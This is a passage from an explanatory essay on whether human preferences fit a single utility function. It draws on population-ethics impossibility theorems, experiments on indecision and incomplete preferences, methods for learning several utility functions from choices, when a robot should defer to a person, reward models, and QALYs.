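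It is hard to settle whether this is irrational. Thornley's rule never makes either patient take an option they consider worse than another available one. It uses past choices only to narrow a choice that their preferences leave open. The drawback is that the list of options a patient has turned down can only grow. After turning down surgery, the patient acts as if they preferred medication to every worse version of surgery, although they still cannot rank medication against those versions. Over many choices, their behaviour may look increasingly like that of someone with complete preferences.

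A program with incomplete preferences needs to plan ahead or keep a record of the options it has turned down. It also needs to detect when that record is out of date. If the patient develops a bad reaction to the medication, the medication's scores fall, and the later surgery may now be the best option left. The program should not then refuse the surgery because of a choice it made before the reaction.

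### Eckersley's argument from population ethics

The exploitation argument is a reason to complete a person's preferences, but Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should leave some options unranked. He starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist.

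The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems showing that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a set of conditions that each seem hard to reject. The simplest theorem in Eckersley's paper involves four conditions, which we can illustrate with four populations:

- P₁ has a million people with very good lives, at a welfare level of 100.
- P₂ has a million people at 101 and an enormous number of others at 1, whose lives are barely worth living.
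- P₃ has as many people as P₂, all at 2.
- P₄ has as many people as P₂, all at 3.

P₂ is not worse than P₁, because everyone in P₁ is better off in P₂ and the extra people have lives worth living (the Dominance Addition condition). If the extra group is large enough, P₃ is at least as good as P₂, because welfare in P₃ is equally distributed and most people are better off (Inequality Aversion). P₄ is better than P₃, because everyone is better off (Egalitarian Dominance). But P₁ is at least as good as P₄, because some population of very good lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living (the Quality Condition). In a complete ranking, "not worse than" means "at least as good as", so these judgements together imply that P₁ is better than itself.

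Any single utility function ranks every pair of populations, so it must violate at least one condition. Eckersley notes that learning the function from people's judgements would not help, because a learned function also ranks every pair. One of the two alternatives he proposes is a partial ranking, which can leave some of the four comparisons open. At least two must be open, because transitivity would settle a single open comparison from the other three.

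The other alternative is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that P₁ is better than P₄. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so their probabilities of being broken add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one condition has a chance of 25 per cent or more. For a circle with k steps, at least one has a chance of 1/k or more. A system could then act when one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and ask a person otherwise.

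The impossibility theorem is sound, and a partial ranking does not fully escape it. If P₁ and P₂ are unranked, P₂ is still not worse than P₁, so Dominance Addition holds. The other three conditions require one population to be better than another, or at least as good, and an unranked pair doesn't satisfy that. Since at least two comparisons must be unranked, at least one of these three conditions fails. Eckersley calls such a condition "uncertainly satisfied". The partial ranking doesn't meet the condition, though it is an improvement over asserting the opposite of what the condition requires.

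The exploitation argument also applies again when a system leaves comparisons open. If the system leaves P₁ unranked against both P₂ and P₄, it may swap P₄ for P₁ and then P₁ for P₂. But P₄ is better than P₃, which is at least as good as P₂, so the system ends up with something worse than it started with. It would need the same protection as the knee patient, such as a record of what it has turned down.

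Eckersley accepts that no way of acting on unranked options is ideal, and that a system sampling from an uncertain ranking will sometimes break the conditions. His case therefore depends on the judgement that breaking different conditions occasionally is better than always breaking the same one. He defends this by noting that people disagree about which condition to give up, so building one answer into a powerful system would be irresponsible. This argument from moral disagreement is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Someone who is confident that one of the conditions is false can keep a single utility function without contradiction.

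The theorem also applies to fewer decisions than Eckersley's conclusion suggests. The circle arises only when the populations being compared differ in size. A health service that funds fertility treatment affects how many people will exist, but a surgeon choosing between two operations for one patient usually does not, and neither does a car choosing between two speeds on an ordinary trip. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and fairness, and cites impossibility results about fair risk scores. Each of those conflicts would need its own theorem to rule out a single utility function.

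## Do people's preferences have the structure that the theorems assume?

Most experiments on choice cannot detect gaps in people's preferences because participants have to pick an option whether or not they prefer it. To test whether preferences are complete, economists need to offer another response, such as waiting, leaving the choice to chance or answering "I don't know".

### Letting people decline to choose

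*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. They could commit to a choice in the first of two sessions or wait until the second. Committing early earned a small bonus, so anyone who considered the options equally good had no reason to wait. *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006) reports that people's preferences were significantly incomplete.

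In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with headsets that cost about the same but had different features. One group had to choose a headset from every menu. The other group could put off the choice. Those who did so and later won a headset paid £1 in one experiment and 50p in another. People who could wait generally chose more consistently when they did choose. But waiting is an imperfect sign of a gap in preferences. In the first experiment, participants could try out the headsets before making a final choice, so some may have waited to learn more about them. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) add that people may wait because their preferences are unstable or because they like to keep their options open.

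Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 main participants to compare pairs of gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. For each pair, participants could prefer either gamble, rank the two exactly the same or say they didn't know. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the answers, and based some bonuses on what the estimate predicted the person would choose from a new pair. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate, so people had a reason to give that answer when they were unsure.

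In all, 39 per cent of participants said at least once that they could not rank two options, close to the 35 per cent who put off a choice in the headset study. But these responses made up only about 3 per cent of all answers, so a single utility function would misdescribe many of these people in only a few of their choices. The share rises when options are harder to compare. Nielsen and Rigotti tested a new group of 200 people with some payouts replaced by unknown amounts or long sums. About half of this group could not rank the most complicated pairs, and 76 per cent said at least once that they could not rank a pair. Choosing a treatment involves more than comparing two amounts of money, so the share is probably higher than 3 per cent in medicine.

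When people say they don't know which of two gambles they prefer, they do not seem to mean that the gambles are tied. When Nielsen and Rigotti paired a gamble with itself, 93 per cent of people called it a tie and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. The gambles that people could not rank also had less similar payouts than the gambles they called ties. We would expect the opposite if people hesitated because the differences were too small to notice.

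Halevy and colleagues object that the payment rule does not guarantee honest answers, and that people who wanted a coin toss could not convey this to the algorithm. Still, when participants had stated a preference, their choices matched it 86 per cent of the time in another part of the experiment, which paid them directly for what they chose.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, found incomplete preferences mainly where people did not know the probabilities. Participants won €15 if they drew a ball of their chosen colour, red or black, from one of two urns. Over 21 choices, the first urn's mix of colours was known and changed by five balls at a time, while the second urn's mix was unknown and stayed the same. Participants could pick an urn or let a fair random device pick it. Someone with a definite estimate of the second urn's mix could find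 the urns equally good in at most one of the 21 choices, yet about half the participants used the device more than once. When a safe payment replaced the unknown urn, hardly anyone used it more than once. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), also classes about half the participants as having incomplete preferences.

Nielsen and Rigotti, however, found that unknown probabilities made little difference. When they told new participants the probability, 37 per cent still answered "don't know" at least once. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Nielsen and Rigotti's participants who answered "don't know" did so for only about 3 of 50 pairs on average. Someone whose gaps were that rare would often use Cettolin and Riedl's device once or not at all.

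A single utility function can't represent people with gaps like these, but gaps alone can't show that a finite set of functions would fail too. Every experiment has finitely many options, so some finite set of functions represents any transitive rankings of them. It would be more useful to know how many functions people need and whether that number grows with the number of options. In *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, Feldman and Zhou (2022) registered an experiment that comes closer to answering this. It measures each person's utility as a range and tests how well a set of functions summarises their choices.

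### When people toss a coin

People may leave a choice to chance because they prefer a coin toss to either option. In the knee example, a toss between surgery and medication averages 5 on both functions, so someone who follows the worst-case rule prefers it to either treatment. The rule scores every option, so this person's preferences have no gaps.

Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, studied a conflict between money and fairness in a game with 192 people. One player proposed how to divide €20, and if the receiver rejected the offer, neither got anything. For each possible offer, the receiver could accept, reject or choose a probability of accepting. Of the receivers, 86.5 per cent left at least two offers to chance, and 66 per cent of those who randomised were willing to pay to do so. Someone who considered accepting and rejecting equally good would not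 pay to randomise, so Ong and Qiu take the payments as evidence of indecision.

But a person with complete preferences who likes to hedge would also pay. According to Halevy and colleagues, Cettolin and Riedl later took an unwillingness to pay for mixing as the sign of a gap in preferences, because someone who mixes to hedge should be willing to pay. Payment is therefore treated as evidence for a gap in one study and against a gap in the other.

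Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between ties, hedging and gaps. Their 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could randomize between the two. For each shape, they also stated what chance of winning would make a lottery as good as the bet. They could give a range instead of one number, and a coin toss would decide between the bet and any lottery within that range.

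Suppose someone's range reaches 55 per cent for both shapes. They then accept a coin toss between a 54 per cent lottery and a bet on the left shape instead of the lottery itself, and they do the same for the right shape. Picking one of these two coin tosses at random gives a 52 per cent chance of winning, whichever shape is larger. Someone who likes hedging should rank this random pick at least as high as the lottery, but 52 per cent is worse than 54. The common models of hedging therefore require the tops of the two ranges to add up to no more than 100 per cent. In rounds where participants gave a range, the tops added up to 126 per cent on average.

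When participants split their bet, their answers fitted a tie 32 per cent of the time and a very general model of complete preferences with hedging another 38 per cent. Halevy and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 per cent to incomplete preferences. This is a cautious estimate, because someone with incomplete preferences can also give answers that hedging would explain. The researchers suggest that a set of probabilities that must all agree on which option is better may describe the data more simply. Because there are only two possibilities, that the left shape is larger or that the right one is, these probabilities form a single range, and two functions, one for each end, are enough to represent it.

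### Do people choose in circles?

Gaps in preferences are compatible with transitivity, but no set of utility functions could represent cycles under the unanimity rule. In 1969, Tversky reported cycles in people's choices between gambles. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that apparent cycles mostly reflect variation in people's choices.

Suppose a driver's ranking of the car's three speeds changes from day to day, and matches each of the three engineers' rankings a third of the time. The driver then chooses medium over slow on two-thirds of days, fast over medium on two-thirds, and slow over fast on two-thirds. The usual choices form a cycle, although the driver's ranking is transitive every day. We can check whether variation of this kind could explain someone's choices by adding up the three proportions. A transitive ranking agrees with at most two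 steps of a cycle, so

P(medium ≻ slow) + P(fast ≻ medium) + P(slow ≻ fast) ≤ 2.

The driver's total is exactly 2. If each proportion were 75 per cent, the total would be 2.25, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce it.

Forcing people to choose seems to produce more cycles. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave their participants the same comparisons without the "don't know" and tie options, 4.0 per cent of the choices broke transitivity, compared with 1.7 per cent of strict preferences when those options were available. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that people often become intransitive when they have to choose between incomparable options.

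Gaps explain only part of the difference. Among the forced choices that broke transitivity, 29 per cent involved a pair that the person had otherwise left unranked or tied, compared with 22 per cent of the transitive ones. Occasional mistakes could account for a rate as low as 1.7 per cent, so these results are not evidence against representing preferences with a finite set of utility functions, or even a single one.

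*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which people could choose several options from each menu. Stable preferences, with or without ties and options left unranked, explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of participants well. Neither a single utility function nor the study's models of incomplete preferences explained the other participants' choices well.

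### Refusing to trade

A finite set of utility functions also cannot represent strict priority if the criteria vary continuously. Someone who always picks the safer option may give safety strict priority, or may look only at safety to save effort. We cannot tell which from a list of their choices, because a weighted sum with a large enough weight on safety would lead to the same choices from any finite list of options. Raising the stakes on the other criterion is a better test, because someone who was taking a shortcut should then start to notice the cost or discomfort they had ignored.

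Even a refusal to sell something at any price is weak evidence that a person gives it strict priority over money. Suppose a person's utility for extra money can never exceed 10, and losing a hand has a utility of −1,000. They would refuse to sell the hand for any sum, but they would accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing it for a benefit worth 0.01, because the expected loss is 0.001. A single utility function describes this person, whereas someone who gave the hand strict priority would refuse the risk. To tell the two apart, we have to ask about small risks as well as prices.

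Most of Ong and Qiu's receivers did not give strict priority to either money or equality. Receivers who put money first would have accepted every offer that paid them anything, while those who put equality first would have rejected every unequal offer, since a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Instead, receivers often chose a probability of accepting between zero and one, and were more likely to accept a larger share. People may be less willing to compromise when lives are at risk, as in medicine or on the road, than when dividing €20.

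### Judging each risk on its own

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that people give each complete outcome a utility and then average these utilities. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) compares this with averaging each criterion separately and then combining the averages.

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug for two equally sick patients and can toss a coin to decide who gets it. The doctor dislikes inequality and scores each division of the drug as √x₁ + √x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the patients' shares.

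- If the doctor scores each outcome first, the score is √1 + √0 = 1 whoever wins the toss. The toss averages 1, the same as giving the dose to either patient outright.
- If the doctor averages each patient's share first, each gets half a dose on average. The toss then scores √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41.

The first method depends only on whether the final division is equal, while the second depends on whether the patients have equal chances. The second method violates independence, because it ranks giving the dose to either patient equally but ranks a toss between them higher. No set of utility functions can reproduce this ranking by averaging, because if giving the dose to either patient ties on every function, the toss ties with both. A single number for each option can still reproduce it, as the second method's scores do, including the score of 1.41. Such preferences are therefore a problem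 for averaging utilities, whether with one function or many, but not for using a single score.

Judging each criterion separately also ignores whether bad outcomes coincide. Suppose two car designs each have two brakes, either of which can stop the car, and each brake fails on 1 per cent of trips. If the brakes in one design never fail on the same trip, that car can always stop, whereas if those in the other always fail together, that car has no working brake on 1 per cent of trips. Someone who judges each brake separately would rank the two designs equally.

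Ke and Zhang's theory also covers people who judge some criteria together and others separately, or who judge one criterion in light of another. For example, a patient might judge the risk of disability differently depending on how long they expect to live. Ke and Zhang apply the theory to income and prove that people who judge more of their income sources together find it easier to avoid plainly inferior options. Their results describe what such preferences would look like, but it would take experiments to find out how many patients or drivers have them.

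### What an unranked pair can mean

A person who answers "I don't know" may lack information, find the comparison vague or answer differently on another day. The options may also be on a par in Ruth Chang's sense. Costa-Gomes and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's 1997 distinction between "tentative" gaps in preferences, which come from limited information, and "assertive" gaps, which come from unresolved conflicts between values.

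The gaps in the shapes experiment are tentative, because everyone wants to bet on the larger shape and would know which to choose if they knew the areas. But Halevy and colleagues found that hesitation depended on more than how little people knew. People picked the larger shape about as often with squares (58 per cent of the time) as with rectangles (55 per cent), yet they gave at least one range in 32 per cent of rounds with squares and 54 per cent with rectangles. Squares differ in one length and rectangles in two, so some of the hesitation may come from weighing one difference against another.

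Random error is harder to rule out. When Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had to choose from the same pairs, they reversed 14 per cent of the preferences they had stated. If we count every reversal as a hidden gap, 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences. But random error alone could produce a figure almost that high. If people slipped at random on 7 per cent of about 45 comparisons, 96 per cent of them would reverse at least one.

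Better evidence comes from where the reversals occurred. They were most common for the pairs that other participants said they could not rank, with a correlation of about 0.8. But people also slip more often on close calls, so some of these reversals may still be noise. (A later section reports instability in judgements about kidney allocation.)

Vagueness doesn't change which utility functions we need. If "at least as good" is vague, it can be made precise in several acceptable ways, each of which could give a complete ranking. A comparison is then borderline when those rankings disagree, which is also when the unanimity rule leaves a pair unranked.

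### Hard choices and the limits of optimisation

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) uses Chang's account of hard choices to argue that some choices are beyond an optimising machine. To show that hard choices do not always come from ignorance, Chang describes someone who has tried both apple pie and lemon sorbet, knows how each tastes to them, and is choosing purely by taste. If neither seems tastier, and adding cream to the pie does not change that, there seems to be nothing left to find out.

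Chang also rejects the view that the two desserts cannot be compared at all, because people facing hard choices sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to pick one of the options. In her view, when the existing reasons do not settle the choice, a person can create a new one by committing to an option.

Goodman argues that a machine-learning system needs an objective function, which gives each result a single number. One number per option cannot represent parity, so the system cannot represent a hard choice. Only a person can settle such a choice, by making a commitment.

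Goodman adds that designers have no obvious way to tell in advance which choices will be hard, so they cannot keep the system away from them. Observing people's choices does not solve the problem either. If Alice chooses pie over sorbet, a program with a single utility function infers that she ranks the pie at least as high. Since she likes pie better with cream, the program predicts that she will also choose pie with cream over the sorbet. But if the pie and the sorbet are on a par, she might choose the sorbet even when the pie comes with cream.

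Some choices may seem hard only because the machine lacks information. A patient who cannot decide between surgery and medication may know little about life after either, and further questions might reveal a preference. Chang's dessert example is meant to rule this out, but it assumes that people know their own tastes once they have tried the options, and the reversals in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment give some reason to doubt that. But telling people the exact probabilities barely reduced the gaps, so information about the outcomes is unlikely to remove every hard choice.

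Goodman's assumption that the system needs a single number is easier to challenge. A program can keep several utility functions and leave two options unranked when the functions disagree, so Goodman's argument applies only to programs that maximise one number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing incomplete preferences with utilities that are intervals or lists of numbers.

Lists of numbers can represent some preferences that intervals cannot. Suppose we give each treatment an interval and rank one treatment above another only when its whole interval is higher. For the first patient, this fails on the same four treatments as the utility function with a threshold did: A, B, C and A′, which is worse than A on both measures and which the patient cannot rank against B or C. The patient prefers A to A′ and B to C, so A's interval must be wholly above that of A′, and B's wholly above C's.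 But then either A's interval is wholly above C's or B's is wholly above that of A′, and the patient cannot rank either pair. A list of two numbers, months and functioning, correctly represents the patient's preferences among all four treatments.

Goodman's point about commitment holds despite this objection. A program with several utility functions can detect that its model of the patient leaves surgery and medication unranked, but the patient still has to commit to one. If they commit to surgery, a single utility function may describe all their later choices. A program that learned only from those choices would infer that the patient had preferred surgery all along.

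## Can a machine learn several utility functions from people's choices?

A program that learns what people want usually has little evidence except their choices. Most such programs assume that a single utility function produced these choices and look for the one that fits them best.

### Fitting one score to pairs of options

Suppose the patient with the damaged knee answers a series of questions, each of which offers two treatments and asks for the better one. The program gives each treatment a utility and assumes that the patient usually, but not always, picks the treatment with the higher number. The standard formula for the chance that the patient picks x over y is

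P(x over y) = exp(u(x)) / [exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y))],

where exp(u) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power u. Only the gap between the two utilities matters. A gap of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent.

The program adjusts the utilities until the product of the chances they give to all the picks it has seen is as large as possible. If the patient picks surgery over medication in seven answers out of ten, and the program has no other data, the best-fitting utility for surgery is about 0.85 higher than the one for medication, which gives surgery a 70 per cent chance of being picked.

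Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952. As Benavoli and Azzimonti explain, it describes someone who adds a random error to each utility before comparing the two. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the formula becomes

P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. The two formulas give very similar predictions.

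A program can also skip utilities and learn a rule that predicts which of two options a person will choose. Such a rule can reproduce cycles, which no utility function can. But Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that a program needs a lot of data to learn regularities such as transitivity this way, while a utility function guarantees them.

### Letting people keep several options

Whichever method the program uses, a patient who must pick one option cannot show that they have no preference. Benavoli and Azzimonti therefore also consider menus from which a person may keep more than one option. In their example, Alice tastes cupcakes that differ only in how much butter they contain. She has two hidden utility functions, such as taste and softness, and keeps every cupcake that no other cupcake beats on both.

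The program sees only what Alice keeps and rejects. If she keeps two cupcakes, neither beats the other on both functions. If she rejects one, some cupcake that she kept beats it on both, though she doesn't say which. To allow for mistakes, the model turns these conditions into probabilities. If one option leads another by d₁ on the first function and d₂ on the second, the chance that neither seems better on both is

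1 − Φ(d₁/σ)Φ(d₂/σ) − Φ(−d₁/σ)Φ(−d₂/σ).

With σ = 1, this is almost 100 per cent for surgery and medication, where the leads are 10 and −10, but about 4 per cent when one treatment leads by 2 on both functions.

The program then has to find two whole curves that make Alice's selections likely. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) gives each hidden function its own Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any data, the program typically assumes only that similar cupcakes have similar utilities. Each selection makes some curves more probable and others less. The result is a best estimate of each utility with a margin of error.

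Benavoli and Azzimonti tested the method on artificial choices from 200 menus, each with three cupcakes drawn from a set of 60. The program recovered the shape of both hidden functions. They then generated new choices with a different rule, under which Alice keeps only the cupcakes that rank first on at least one function. A program based on the old rule learned curves that crossed in the wrong place, while one based on the new rule learned them correctly. Learning utilities therefore also requires the right assumption about how a person turns them into choices.

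A person's choices give some evidence about which rule they follow. In another example, a person keeps two extreme options from each of two menus and, in one menu, drops a compromise, much as the knee patient might drop physiotherapy. The joint probability of these two selections is 71 per cent under the rule that requires a first place and 35 per cent under the rule that keeps every undominated option.

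*Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings* (Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier, 2020) uses a neural network instead. The network gives each option a list of numbers, one for each utility function, and predicts that the person will choose the undominated options. Training reduces two main penalties.

- The first applies when another option beats one that the person kept. Suppose the kept option scores (2, 5) and another scores (3, 7). The other option leads by 1 and 2, and the penalty is the smaller lead plus a margin of 1, which makes 2. If the other option scored (3, 3), there would be no penalty.
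- The second applies when nothing beats an option that the person rejected. The network finds the option that comes closest to beating it on every function, and the penalty is the total amount by which that option falls short, again with a margin.

A third penalty discourages the network from giving very different scores to similar options, and a fourth keeps the scores close to zero.

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier tried this on 14 artificial problems, mostly with 40,960 menus of ten options each. They scored the network by averaging the share of kept options and the share of rejected options that it predicted correctly. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. The network scored higher than that on every problem and above 90 per cent on five. None of the choices came from people, so although the results show that the method can work when choices are based on several criteria, they don't show that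 people choose that way.

### How many functions?

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier fixed the number of functions at two, although some of their problems had five underlying criteria. As the example with three symptoms showed, two functions cannot always replace a larger number, so this limit may explain some of the network's errors.

Benavoli and Azzimonti report that their model works well if it has at least as many functions as the person has criteria. If the number of criteria is unknown, the program can try several numbers of functions. For each one, it predicts each selection from all the others, and it keeps the number with the best overall score.

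This test selects for accurate prediction, which is not quite what a safety-critical decision needs. Suppose a patient has three concerns, and the third, a fear of losing their speech, affects only one menu in 200. Leaving it out lowers the program's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, which random error in the data could easily hide. The program would then choose two functions and rank treatments that the patient cannot rank, in the cases where speech is at risk.

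### What the choices leave open

Even unlimited, error-free choices would determine only the order of each function's values, so the learned functions cannot be averaged over a lottery's outcomes unless the menus include lotteries. The functions are also unlabeled, so a doctor would have to inspect them to find out whether one tracks pain or time in hospital.

When a patient keeps two treatments as options, the program can determine whether the patient values them equally or cannot rank them only if another set of options includes a slightly improved version of one of them.

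A deeper problem is that people make mistakes, and a program has to separate their mistakes from their preferences. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, what a person wants and how they turn their wants into actions. Suppose a patient never takes their evening tablet. Here are three explanations:

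- The patient wants to skip the tablet and acts on that wish.
- The patient wants to take it but always does the opposite of what they want.
- The patient doesn't care and skips it from habit.

All three predict the same behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, because we can always suppose that the person would act the same way whatever they wanted. Observing the patient for longer does not help, since the result holds even if the program knows what the patient would do in every situation.

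Mindermann and Armstrong argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails here, although scientists often choose this way between theories that fit the data equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The three explanations above are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A more sensible explanation, that the patient wants to stay well but becomes forgetful when tired, is longer because it has to describe both the wish and the lapses. The argument is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

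The program therefore needs an assumption that it cannot get from the choices. The standard formula assumes that people pick the option with the higher utility more often than not. If we reversed every utility and assumed that people tend to pick the lower one, the formula would make the same predictions. The standard assumption is sensible for most deliberate choices, but it fails when people repeat the same mistake. A program that used it would infer that the forgetful patient prefers to skip the tablet.

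### Forced choices that look like mistakes

A program can also see mistakes where there are none. Benavoli and colleagues model a patient who has two utility functions and never misjudges either, but has to pick a winner every time. The patient settles each conflict by giving the first function a weight w and the second 1 − w. Since they have no settled exchange rate between the two, w varies from one question to the next. Its average is t, and it varies less when a number s is larger. If x leads y by d₁ and d₂ on the two functions, the chance that the patient picks x is approximately

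Φ([t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂] / (τ |d₁ − d₂|)), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s).

This has the same form as the bell-curve formula for a person with one utility function who makes random errors. The single function would be t times the first plus (1 − t) times the second. But the apparent noise, τ|d₁ − d₂|, is no longer constant. It is largest when x is much better on one function and much worse on the other.

We can apply this to the knee patient with t = 0.5 and s = 25, which gives τ = 0.1. Surgery scores 10 and 0, medication 0 and 10, physiotherapy 4 and 4, and the improved operation 11 and 0.

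| Comparison | Leads on the two functions | Lead on the average | Apparent noise | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved operation or surgery | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Almost 100% |
| Improved operation or medication | 11, −10 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 59% |
| Surgery or medication | 10, −10 | 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Surgery or physiotherapy | 6, −4 | 1 | 1.0 | 84% |

The improved operation has the same average lead over surgery as over medication, yet the patient picks it over surgery almost every time and over medication 59 per cent of the time. One utility function with constant noise cannot reproduce this. If the patient picks surgery and medication equally often, such a model must give the two the same utility, so the improved operation must be equally likely to be picked over either.

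If we fit the standard formula to equal numbers of answers from the first three comparisons, it predicts 85, 75 and 35 per cent instead of 100, 59 and 50. The program would report that the patient leans towards medication over surgery, although they have no such preference. More answers to the same questions would not correct this.

The result depends on how people resolve conflicts. Benavoli and colleagues note that other random methods have a similar effect. But if the patient used the same weight every time, their choices would be perfectly consistent, one utility function would fit them all, and the gap would not show in the data. In the laboratory, people changed their minds most often about pairs that other people could not rank. This fits a varying weight, though options of nearly equal value could produce the same pattern.

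### When a program has reason to ask

Mistaking a gap for an error matters when a program must decide whether to consult the person. Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that can act, do nothing or defer. They assume that its only goal is to maximise the person's utility, that it learns this utility from honest answers, and that asking carries no penalty. They prove the following for a person with one utility function.

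| | Robot certain of the utility | Robot uncertain of the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes no errors | Asking is as good as the better action | Asking is at least as good as either action |
| Person makes errors | Asking is never best | It depends on the errors and the uncertainty |

For example, suppose a proposal is equally likely to be 6 points better for the person than the status quo or 4 points worse. If the robot acts alone, the average gain is 1. If it asks someone who never errs, the average gain is 3, because they accept the good proposal and refuse the bad one. If the person errs 20 per cent of the time, asking gains 2 on average, and it is better than acting alone until the error rate reaches 40 per cent. But if the robot is certain that the proposal is 1 point better, asking a person who errs 20 per cent of the time gains only 0.8 on average, so it acts alone.

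If the robot is certain and right, little is lost by not asking. But a program can act as if it were certain without good reason, as a neural network does when it outputs one utility for each option with no margin of error. If asking also slightly reduces utility, such a program never asks, even when the person makes no errors.

Benavoli and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it and had a robot learn from them using four methods. One method produced only a single best estimate, and the robot never chose to ask when using it. The other three tracked uncertainty and led to similar decisions, with the most precise method coming closest to the best possible decisions. Even a rough estimate of uncertainty was therefore better than none. However, every simulated person had a single utility function,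 so the simulations did not test what happens when someone's preferences have gaps.

For people with gaps in their preferences, Benavoli and colleagues rely on the forced-choice result. A patient who makes no errors but has to pick a winner belongs in the first row of the table, yet the robot places them in the second, where it may have no reason to ask. They conclude that people should be able to say that they cannot rank two options. This is good advice, although an uncertain robot may still ask someone who seems to make errors. With forced choices, the robot loses the guarantee that asking is at least as good as acting alone.

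Benavoli and colleagues state that recording gaps restores a version of this guarantee. If the person makes no errors, neither action beats asking on every utility function. This is true for any particular pair of functions, but it can fail when the robot averages over several possibilities. In their model, the person keeps the status quo if they cannot rank the proposal against it. Suppose the proposal's advantages over the status quo on two utility functions are equally likely to be 10 and −1 or −1 and 10. The person cannot rank the proposal in either case and refuses it, so asking gains nothing, while acting alone gains an average of 4.5 on each function. A robot that follows the averages would therefore act without asking.

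### Reward models for language models

Developers use the same kind of data to train language models. The model writes two answers to a question, a person picks the better one, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. Benavoli and colleagues consider this procedure flawed from the start because people usually have to choose one of the two answers. The objection is strongest when one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, because choices look noisiest where two utility functions conflict.

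Some reward models have several components. One design gives an answer separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and politeness, then combines them in a weighted sum. Another learns a few functions, φ₁ to φ_K, from everyone's choices and gives each person i their own weights:

uᵢ(x) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x) + … + wᵢ_Kφ_K(x).

The program has to estimate only K weights for a new user, which takes far fewer choices than estimating a whole utility function. Developers can choose K by checking how well the model predicts choices left out of its training data.

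However, each person's weighted sum is still a single utility function that ranks every pair of answers, no matter how large K is. Better predictions from a larger K show that people differ from one another in more ways, not that any one person has several utility functions.

Suppose half the people comparing answers care only about accuracy and the other half only about friendliness. When one answer is more accurate and the other is friendlier, a single score for everyone predicts at most half of their choices correctly. Two shared utility functions, one for accuracy and one for friendliness, can predict every choice if each person has their own weights, even though everyone in this group can rank any two answers.

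Now suppose that everyone cares about both qualities, cannot rank such a pair and picks at random. Each answer again gets half the picks, but personal weights no longer improve the predictions because everyone behaves alike. Adding functions therefore helps only in the earlier group, whose members can rank the pair. To tell the two groups apart, developers would need to ask the same person about similar pairs several times, or let people say that they cannot rank two answers.

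A program could instead keep a range of plausible weights for each person and leave a pair unranked when different weights in the range would rank it differently. The range represents uncertainty about the person's weight, not a set of utility functions that the person holds, and it narrows as the program records more choices. For the knee patient, whose weight varies around 0.5 from one question to the next, the estimate would settle close to a single value. The program would then rank almost every pair of treatments, including pairs that the patient still cannot rank.

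## What is lost when health is reduced to one number?

Medicine has long used a single utility function, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). It multiplies length of life by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One year in full health and two years at a weight of 0.5 are each worth one QALY.

If we use functioning as the weight, so that 40 points become 0.4, the first patient's three treatments have these values:

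| Treatment | Months of life | Weight | Quality-adjusted months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.4 | 24 |
| B | 36 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| C | 30 | 0.7 | 21 |

The patient prefers B to C, and the QALYs give the same order. But the QALYs also place A between B and C, although the patient cannot rank A against either. A's position comes from the formula and depends heavily on the weights. With a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.4, A would tie with B.

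### How health states get their weights

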